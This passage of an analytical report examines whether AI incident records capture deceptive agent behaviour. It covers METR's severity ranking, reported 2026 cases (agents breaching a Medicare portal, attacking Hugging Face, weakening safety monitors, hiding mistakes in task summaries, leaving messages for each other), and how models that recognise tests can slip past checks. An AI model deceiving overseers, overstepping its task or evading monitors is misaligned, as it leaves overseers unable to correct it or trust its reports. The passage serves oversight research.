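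The study can't provide a rate of scheming, because data from X doesn't show how many interactions there were in which a model could have schemed but didn't. According to Eastern Eye, most of the people who posted this year's incidents were software developers using AI at work, so the figures also largely describe one profession that took up agents early.

### METR's severity ranking

METR grades severity more directly in its list of agent incidents, which it compiled for its Frontier Risk Report on February and March 2026 and has since updated. It rates each of 44 incidents for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers conduct within the bounds of the task, and the highest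 covers resistance to a human investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent did something that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. Some came close to the severity an agent would need to start running copies of itself without authorization, but METR judged that the agents were far from able to keep such copies running against a determined effort to shut them down.

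The list did not yet include the laboratory cases of July 2026. By October, the OECD's monitor had an entry on two OpenAI agents that disabled or weakened internal safety monitors, a kind of act missing from METR's 44 cases. A new and more serious type of incident had appeared within months, as the competence argument predicts. But better disclosure would produce the same change, and METR cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

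The same ambiguity affects the comparison between models. Of the 21 incidents that came from Anthropic's system cards, 13 involved Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview had a longer measured time horizon than Opus 4.6, so the counts are consistent with misbehavior increasing with capability. But a developer decides how closely to examine each model and how many cases to describe. Without the number of runs behind each card, the difference between 13 incidents and one is weak evidence about which model misbehaves more often.

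### A recorded shift towards misuse

MIT AI Risk Repository provides the longest series of incident shares, covering the AI Incident Database from 2021 to 2025, and it shows a shift that the competence argument does not emphasize. The share of incidents caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness fell. The share in which someone intended the harm rose every year, as did the share that the classifier attributed to a human rather than to the AI. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also made up a growing share. MIT AI Risk Initiative adds that the share of false or misleading information has risen since 2022, and that systems for generating images, video or voices now account for about half of reported incidents.

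The mix did change, so premise 3 is false if it means that the shares stay constant. Better technology was very likely part of the reason, because a cloned voice is no use to a fraudster until it sounds like the person. But the change made the record more mundane. The first effect of greater capability seen in the data was to give better tools to people who already meant harm. This is compatible with CSET's finding that harm correlates only weakly with model capabilities, since one family of generators can add many incidents to a category without the most advanced models causing more harm in general.

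The falling share of capability failures doesn't necessarily mean there are fewer of them. If 40 of 100 incidents are capability failures one year and 60 of 300 are a few years later, their share has halved while their number has grown by half. The drop could mean that systems improved, or only that fraud grew faster. Reporting could also have skewed the shares, because a fake video of a politician is more likely to become public than a clerk's faulty software. Constant errors in the language model's labelling would mostly cancel out of the trend, but changes in what people submit would not.

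The series also ends before the summer of 2026. Atherton counted 11 agent and cybersecurity entries for May to July, and they would have to grow about twelvefold to match the other 137 in the batch, even if the others stayed constant. How much such a shift matters depends on how far ahead a defender is planning. A hospital or bank setting next year's budget can reasonably assume that fraud, errors and bad configuration will still make up most recorded incidents. A research programme on deception may need five years to produce a usable method, and in the five years to 2025, reports involving generators of fake images and voices grew to half of the total.

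### Data that would separate the explanations

The competing explanations for a rising count of agent incidents make different predictions, which a developer with access to its own logs could check.

| Explanation | Incidents per run, with the same monitor | What else would be true |
|---|---|---|
| More use | Flat | The count grows in step with the number of runs |
| Longer and freer tasks | Rises | Incidents per hour of work stay roughly flat when agents have the same permissions |
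| Models more inclined to misbehave | Rises | Newer models do worse than older ones on identical tasks |
| More detection or reporting | Flat | Public reports grow, but a random sample of runs shows no change |

The most useful single measurement would come from applying one fixed monitor to a random sample of runs from each period. Using today's monitor on last year's stored transcripts would keep better detection from looking like more misbehaviour. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 runs, detecting a doubling with 80% reliability would take about 240,000 runs from each period. That is feasible for a large developer, since Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for its own incidents. The monitor would still miss any misbehaviour that agents hid from it, so the result would mislead if newer models hid more.

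Running the same tests on successive models isolates each model's tendency to misbehave. Anthropic did this when it re-ran the Mythos 5 incident, and two newer models did better. These tests don't measure exposure, so the number of incidents could grow even as a company made each model safer.

Outsiders have fewer options, but the Observatory could add a control group by counting posts about harmless agent faults, such as crashes or unfinished tasks. If those posts had also grown about fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026, wider use would explain most of the rise in scheming-related incidents. If they had grown only 1.7-fold, like the posts that passed the first screening, the evidence that the agents' behaviour had changed would be much stronger.

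Driverless cars have a usable public record because regulators require crash reports and the industry publishes its mileage. The equivalent for agents would be compulsory incident reports and the number of runs, broken down by what the agents had permission to do. Existing laws provide little of this. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes California's law and, from 2027, New York's as requiring a handful of frontier developers to report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events to the authorities, without requiring anyone to publish the reports.

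## Whether deceptive failures would show up in incident records

Reporting laws apply only to events that somebody has noticed. Premise 2 of the breach-data argument, that the record is a fair sample of what happens, therefore depends on what goes unnoticed. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice can complain to a bank, the police or a newspaper, and the complaint may become a database entry. When an AI system deceives people successfully, nobody knows there is anything to complain about, so the deception may never be recorded.

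Fraud victims often stay silent too, and the older surveys mentioned earlier suggest that only about 5% of them complain officially. But one complaint is enough to get a scam into a database. If 100 victims each have an independent 5% chance of complaining, the chance that at least one does is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). When a deception stays hidden, nobody complains about it, however many people it affects.

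Suppose that 90 mundane incidents and 10 deceptive ones happen in a year. If half of the mundane incidents and one in 20 of the deceptive ones reach the record, it will contain 45 mundane incidents and, on average, half a deceptive one. Deceptive incidents will then make up about 1% of the record, although they were 10% of the incidents that happened.

The bias has a limit, because a deception that does great damage leaves victims. A company would notice missing money, even if it blamed a human thief. Incident records should therefore be least reliable about deceptions that have done little harm so far, including many precursors that would warn of something worse.

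### What a clean check is worth

Developers need not wait for complaints, since they can test their systems and read the transcripts. How much a clean result should reassure them depends on whether the check would have caught a deceptive system. Let *p* be the probability, before the check, that a system is deceptive, and *d* the chance that the check would catch it if it were. If the check never raises a false alarm, then after it finds nothing the probability of deception is

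*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 10%. If the check would catch deception half the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5.3%. If it would catch deception only one time in 20, the probability falls to 9.5%, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

Repeating a weak check helps only if it can fail for a different reason each time. If each check catches deception one time in 20, ten independent clean results would lower a 10% probability of deception to 6.2%. But if the system evades every check for the same reason, perhaps because it recognizes the monitor, ten clean results leave the probability at 9.5%.

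### Who found the 2026 incidents, and how late

The best-documented delay followed a breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Williams (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the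 breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to tell the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the late notification. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so probably no patient could have complained. The Medicare breach was easier to miss because it did far less harm than the 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank, which exposed the data of about 9.7 million people.

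Anthropic's search of its own records had a similar weakness. The company found its first three incidents by having an AI agent scan 141,000 transcripts, a method it chose because it wanted to disclose quickly. ITPro reports that the agent missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic identified these in August while assembling files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The models had apparently hidden no evidence, yet the search found only three of the four incidents now known. Four cases are too few to give a detection rate, but a search for concealed incidents would presumably do worse.

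CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some of the other incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI officials also knew that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. The company later said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Six independent investigators then helped identify ten more websites where OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site.

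The table gives the dates for some of the 2026 disclosures. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates for two of OpenAI's cases, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that what seems to be one of them happened in October 2025. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack and from press coverage of it.

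| Event | Happened | Found | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model uploaded a file so that it could cite it as a source | Probably October 2025 | 25 May 2026, by OpenAI | 16 September |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine | January 2026 | August, by Anthropic | September |
| Agents took over a German wiki | Spring | By OpenAI, date unclear | Early September, from Reuters |
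| An agent broke into the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | 24 September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol hid mistakes from users in its task summaries | During training | 9 July, by OpenAI | 16 September |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July |

Hugging Face, whose live systems were under attack, disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. Discovery took weeks or months in cases where outsiders had little reason to look.

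Such a list makes detection look quicker than it is because it leaves out incidents nobody has found yet, and those have the longest delays. However, OpenAI's review of billions of runs and the work of outside investigators suggest that people searched much harder in the second half of 2026 than in the first. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection of loss of control has still fallen behind what AI can do.

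Users can miss misbehaviour even in ordinary conversations. Researchers at OpenAI searched for it by starting with chats in which the user's mood had worsened, and found these roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. AI judges reviewing the chats also found some misaligned behaviour that users apparently could not perceive. A record built on complaints would include only the misbehaviour that users noticed.

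### Models that recognize a test

A check is also less useful if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint research with Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about written rules against such conduct before acting. Across more than 180 test environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

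The trained models also became more likely to recognize that they were in a test. The researchers found that removing thoughts about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning made covert actions more common, and inserting such thoughts made them rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing tests more often. In conversations that resembled real use, the training reduced deception by less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two measures are not directly comparable. It does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but it lists test awareness as a possible factor.

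Awareness also rose during training that had nothing to do with scheming, from 2% to 20.6% in one run the research covered. Suppose a check catches half of deceptive systems when they don't recognize it, and none when they do. By the formula above, a clean result lowers a 10% probability to 5.4% if systems recognize 2% of checks, and to 6.3% if they recognize 20.6%. The check becomes nearly worthless only when systems recognize about nine checks in ten, which leaves the probability at 9.5%. The measured increase is therefore a reason to worry about where the trend could lead, but not to discard today's tests. However, researchers detect awareness by reading a model's reasoning, so they would miss any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

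These models date from 2025. The evidence on newer ones is less exact, but Mythos 5 was more candid when told that outsiders would not see its answers, which suggests the same pattern. Models can also misbehave because they suspect they are being tested, as when Mythos 5 dismissed signs that its targets were real.

### Herley's objection

People should be suspicious of a claimed danger that explains its own absence from the data. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that a successful attack proves a system insecure, but no observation proves a system secure, because the next attack might succeed. Nobody can therefore refute a claim that some precaution is necessary for security. If an expert says that accounts are unsafe unless their passwords contain a symbol, a million accounts with plain passwords and no break-ins do not refute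 this, since attackers may not have tried them yet. New attacks can add precautions to the list, but no observation can remove one. Herley concluded that errors accumulate and that defenders have no systematic way to rank their measures.

Any evidence can be taken to support worries about hidden deception by AI. If monitors catch a model lying, that shows the danger is real, and if they catch nothing, the model must be hiding its lies. A rising count can likewise be read as models getting worse, and a falling count as models getting better at concealment. OpenAI comes close to this position when it writes that training may either eliminate scheming or teach a model to conceal it, and that the two outcomes look the same from outside. Someone who reasons this way can justify any budget for work on deception, or on any other undetectable threat. The conclusion of the breach-data argument can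 at least change when the data change.

The rules of probability rule out part of this reasoning. Before a check, a person's estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the example with a 50% detection rate, there is a 5% chance that the check finds deception, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 95% chance that it finds nothing, which would lower it to 5.3%:

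0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 5.3% ≈ 10%

So anyone who would treat a discovery as bad news must treat a clean result as good news, not as a sign of guilt, though the good news may be very small. An advocate can still insist that *d* is close to zero and leave the 10% almost unchanged. Herley's objection holds against that advocate unless they can say how they know *d* or what would change their mind.

### Observations that could settle it

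Herley's criticism applies to open-ended claims about necessity. "Some AI system may be hiding something" is as hard to refute as the rule about passwords, but "this model breaks its rules more often when it believes nobody is checking" could be shown false. The OpenAI and Apollo researchers tested a claim of that sort by editing the models' reasoning. If covert actions had been equally common with and without thoughts of evaluation, that would have been evidence against the claim.

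A developer can also measure *d* directly, by planting known deceptions among ordinary transcripts and counting how many its monitor finds. If the monitor caught 90% of them and then found nothing in the real runs, a 10% probability of deception would fall to 1.1%, which would largely support the sceptic's case. Planted cases might be easier to catch than real ones, so the test needs people who are good at designing difficult ones. It is worth doing because the monitors Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

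If models learn to deceive as they become more capable, we should also see clumsy attempts before skilled ones. Years of growing capability with no clumsy attempts would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Such attempts did appear in 2026, when an agent in AISI's tests edited its earlier posts when someone challenged it, and GPT-5.6 Sol altered its summaries to cover up mistakes. This prediction won't remain a useful test indefinitely, however, because a later fall in clumsy attempts would be as ambiguous as a fall in Carlsmith's warning shots.

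These observations are evidence that some current models hide things to finish a task or cover a mistake, but they are little evidence that a system in use today is concealing a lasting plan of its own. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no evidence its deployed models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming.

A method from intelligence analysis can fix such observations in advance. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, Institute for Security and Technology, February 2026) lists seven indicators to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. It pairs them with warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the signs have appeared only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 requires several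 with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

The scale predates the summer's incidents, so readers can compare it with what followed. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on it. The attack began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but it reached a real company and combined several indicators, which suggests a much higher level. The scale also rates only what people have observed, so perfectly hidden scheming would be rated Level 0, the same as no scheming. And it is easier to say what would raise the level than what would lower it, which is Herley's complaint again.

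### What the new reporting rules will record

Legal reporting duties might correct some of the bias in press reports, but most are triggered by harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined the rules as of April 2026. Under California's SB 53, harm is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by harm that has already occurred, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four high-risk domains and requires signatories to report incidents, but it operates under the same Act.

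Gomez and colleagues found only one reporting trigger that does not require confirmed harm. It is in SB 53 and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. This rule comes closest to covering exotic alignment failures, but a developer can report such a deception only after detecting it. The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered the rules that require confirmed harm, since OpenAI found no sign of injury or damage. New York's similar duties begin in January 2027.

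Gomez and colleagues also point out that, for most types of incident, developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least incentive to share it. This is a reason to make reporting compulsory, and it weakens premise 2 even when no AI system has deceived anybody.

To test reporting criteria, Gomez and colleagues wrote eight and applied them to ten incidents, each of which would be escalated internationally, prompt an alert or be discarded. In one incident, a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. Under the criteria it prompted only an alert, though it is apparently the same event that received the Loss of Control Observatory's highest score for scheming. An alert may be the right outcome for an event that needed no international response, but the result shows how much a severity scale based on harm can differ from one based on conduct.

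The severity scale also had gaps for mundane harms. At its peak, the chatbot Grok was generating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour. Yet neither this case nor psychological harm among ChatGPT users reached Level 4, "severe", in any category. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine those scores. Reporting rules can therefore miss widespread harm from familiar causes for much the same reason that they miss deception, which is that no single event meets the threshold. Anyone correcting the record for missing deceptions has to correct it for these harms too.

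RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds in emergency plans for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger a response.

OpenAI's voluntary framework covers cases that the laws would miss, since it applies to misalignment whether or not it harmed anyone. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. OpenAI has set no timetable for a third track of complex cases, which include those that may require telling a third party. The Hugging Face attack would have gone on this third track, and the Medicare breach presumably would have too, so OpenAI would not have missed a deadline by taking 29 days to notify Australia. OpenAI's senior safety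 and alignment leaders decide what to investigate further.

Each published report will describe what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the behaviour, according to ITPro. The last item is useful for testing premise 2 because, once there are enough reports, readers could compare how many cases came from monitors, employees and outside complaints, and how long each route took. OpenAI hopes that other developers will adopt similar standards and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

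But incident reports will still cover only the cases that somebody caught. To estimate how many cases went undetected, outsiders would need to know how many runs a company searched and how often its monitors find deceptions planted on purpose.

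## Whether the two priorities compete for money, people and attention

Better incident records would improve estimates of the losses from each kind of failure, but they would not settle how to spend additional money. Premise 5 of the breach-data argument is that effort should follow expected loss. A large expected loss is a good reason to look for remedies, but it doesn't show that a remedy exists or that more money would make it work better.

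### Where the next $10 million should go

Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected annual loss is $1 billion from mundane AI failures and $10 billion from exotic ones. A funder with $10 million can pay for either fraud controls or research on deceptive AI.

| Option | Expected loss | Share of loss removed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud controls | $1 billion | 2% | $20 million |
| Research on deception | $10 billion | 0.1% | $10 million |

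The funder should choose the fraud controls, although the exotic loss is ten times as large. The research would be the better choice if it removed more than 0.2% of the exotic loss, because it would then save more than the $20 million that the fraud controls save.

The share removed depends on tractability and neglect. A problem is tractable if extra effort solves a good deal of it, and neglected if few people work on it. Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem usually make the easiest improvements. As a simplification, suppose that each doubling of spending removes 10% of a loss. Adding $10 million to a field that spends $1 billion would then remove about 0.14% of its loss, while adding it to a field that spends $100 million would remove about 1.4%.

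A field may also be small because nobody knows what to do with more money, in which case doubling its budget would remove very little of the problem. A bank can find out whether more spending on fraud controls would help by trying a new check on half of its transfers and comparing the losses. Nobody can run that trial on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Researchers can measure how often a monitor catches planted deceptions, but not how much a better monitor lowers the chance of disaster. More spending could even increase the risk, since training against scheming might teach a model to conceal it.

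The uncertainty doesn't automatically favour fraud controls. Suppose the research is equally likely to remove 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the exotic loss. The average is 0.37%, or $37 million, which is more than the fraud controls would prevent, although the research would prevent less than they would in two of the three cases. But the $10 billion is also a guess. The median superforecaster's probability of extinction from AI was about an eighth of the median AI expert's. If the $10 billion reflects the experts' view, scaling it to the superforecasters' probability gives about $1.3 billion, and the research would have to remove about 1.6% of that to match the fraud controls.

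Nobody has measured how much harm exotic alignment failures would cause or what share of that harm more work would prevent, so people who agree about which AI harms have already occurred can still disagree about where the next grant should go.

### Whether warnings of extinction reduce concern for present harms

The example has one funder choosing between two projects. Critics of the focus on catastrophe often say that public attention works the same way, so time spent discussing extinction is taken from present victims. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses extreme risks, recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks now.

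Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction from AI makes people worry less about its present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

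In each study, participants read five headlines with short introductions, except for a control group that read nothing. One group read only about catastrophic risks, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another only about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

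The warnings worked as warnings. In Study 1 they raised the perceived capability of AI to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and in Study 3 by 0.25. The distraction hypothesis predicts that they would also lower people's ratings of immediate harms. Relative to the control group, the effects on those ratings were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
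|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *P* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would look significant by chance. Only one of the seven effects is clearly distinguishable from zero. Readers of extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted them from it.

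The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall, but it wasn't an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and it asked each person to rate every statement, whereas Study 2 asked each person to rate one of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, a weaker claim than the one in their title. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

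The experiments measured how people felt just after reading five headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also raise their concern about everything at once, whereas a newspaper's front page has limited space and a ministry has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly accepts that the result weighs against distraction in individuals, but considers the question open for funding, expertise and institutional agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

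Two goods are complements if having more of one makes people want more of the other, as with printers and ink, and substitutes if they replace each other, as with butter and margarine. The experiments fit complements slightly better than substitutes among members of the public, but they do not cover legislators. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless treats the experiments as nearly settling the matter.

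*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds some of them weak. The argument assumes that talk of extinction caused the investment and hype that critics complain of, but the release of ChatGPT explains both more simply. It also assumes that the hype draws effort away from present harms, but hype doesn't necessarily do that. The paper takes one version more seriously, because technology executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract governments from current harms, whether or not they talk about extinction.

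Attention to present harms may even help people who worry about catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth. Public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, someone who wants a law requiring developers to report deceptive models might gather more support by first talking about chatbots that harm teenagers.

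US legislators spent time on both children's online safety and catastrophic AI risk within a month in 2026, which is a little evidence about how institutions handle the two priorities. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that in late June members of a House committee reached a bipartisan deal on the Kids Online Safety Act, and that a senator hoped to put the Senate's version into a federal framework for AI. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that in July two representatives introduced a bill that would let the government suspend AI development posing an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither report shows whether one of these efforts would have moved faster without the other.

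### Money and staff

The best available figures on AI safety funding cover philanthropy. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 11 funders with their grants for 2025 and expected grants for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed $60 million and may direct $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million. The 11 funders' grants total roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026.

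Spending on AI safety has grown fast. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord put all spending on reducing AI risk in 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. This growth makes the field less neglected, so an argument from neglect that was sound in 2019 now needs updated figures.

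The bulletin calls its figures best guesses. It counts some money twice, for example when one funder gives to another that passes the money on, and it leaves out some of Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants. It estimates Longview's 2026 figure by doubling what Longview's website showed for the first half of the year.

A larger problem is that "AI safety" includes more than work on exotic failures. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic, which expects to give $100 million in 2026, also covers misuse prevention. No one can tell from the $1.8 billion figure how much goes to research on deception, and it may be well under half.

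A matching total for present harms would be much harder to compile. A bank employee who blocks a transfer to a voice-cloning fraudster also blocks ordinary fraud, and a judge who fines a lawyer for invented citations also hears unrelated cases. Their employers seldom record the cost as spending on AI. Comparing the few hundred million dollars for AI safety with zero would therefore understate spending on present harms, while comparing it with the entire cost of fighting fraud would overstate that spending. As a result, nobody can calculate with confidence how neglected one problem is relative to the other, though it is plausible that far more people work on fraud than on deceptive AI.

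Staff counts have the same problem with definitions. Olson (2026) counted safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her count as roughly 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Mentat notes that the count doesn't come with a definition of safety work, so the 200 could include people who keep ChatGPT from giving harmful advice as well as people who study scheming.

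The figure is also out of date. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The second move alone equals more than a quarter of Olson's count for all four companies.

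### What safety work displaces inside AI companies

Anthropic moved people to safety work mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and nothing suggests that it took them from work on present harms. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports Amodei saying that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays", and the company had gone public only 11 days before.

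OpenAI made a similar trade in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after one of its models escaped its test environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the new monitoring increases computing use by about 20%. If that were true of every job on a fixed stock of machines, about 17% less computing would be left for work other than monitoring.

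Commercial work also competes for the same resources. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cites ten current and former employees who said OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Researchers must apply to executives for computing credits, and people close to the company said it often refused credits to those who did not work on language models or gave them too little to test their ideas. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied the overall claim and said foundational research still took most of the company's computing and investment.

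Hiring follows a similar pattern. In job postings that Epoch AI analysed, the share for sales and related roles rose over a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Epoch cautions that postings show which roles a company wants to fill, not who already works there. Still, a manager who wants to hire another researcher to study deception is more likely to lose the post to sales than to the team that reduces invented citations.

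Mundane and exotic safety work do compete inside these companies, on a smaller scale. The news page for OpenAI's *Safety* work lists protections for teenagers, an update on preventing violence and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, all within two weeks. Some of that work presumably uses the same engineers and computing credits. The $10 million example fairly describes the job of an executive who divides a fixed safety budget.

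### Which remedies are shared, and who pays

Most other people rarely face the choice in that form, because many remedies work against both kinds of failure and different payers fund the rest.

| Remedy | Works against | Who mostly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, meaning only the permissions a task needs | Both | Whoever runs the agent |
| Isolation of risky systems | Both | Whoever runs the agent, above all AI laboratories |
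| Logs and monitoring | Both | AI laboratories and their business customers |
| Incident reporting | Both | Developers who file reports, governments that review them |
| Enforcement against fraud | Mundane only | Banks, police and prosecutors |
| Court rules on AI-invented citations | Mundane only | Courts and law firms |
| Laws against synthetic sexual images | Mundane only | Legislatures, police and online platforms |
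| Detecting hidden goals in models | Exotic only | AI laboratories, foundations and public institutes |
| Studying how training creates hidden goals | Exotic only | AI laboratories, foundations and public institutes |

A bank that cut $10 million from its fraud team would keep the money rather than give it to researchers who look for hidden goals. If a court dropped a rule on citations, Anthropic would gain no computing power. In these cases, ranking mundane failures above exotic ones doesn't help the institution decide how to use its resources, since a bank, for example, has no means of studying how a model's training shaped its aims.

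A few funders can support work on both mundane harms and exotic alignment failures. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, and could pay for audits of hiring software or for research on scheming. A government can fund fraud police, an AI security institute or both. The ranking of the two priorities matters to these funders, so they most need the missing estimates of how tractable each problem is.

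Much of the shared group is ordinary engineering, as OpenAI's current safeguards show. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training environments with restricted privileges, virtual machines that separate a job from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses. The same measures would limit a hacker who had taken over one of the machines.

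Monitoring is only partly a shared remedy for mundane harms and exotic failures, however. A hospital can use a log to find out who opened a patient's file, since the log records the act whatever the person was thinking. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on the model's written reasoning, and the company says a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. So monitoring may fail against a deceptive system unless someone also studies whether written reasoning can be trusted, which is research specific to exotic failures.

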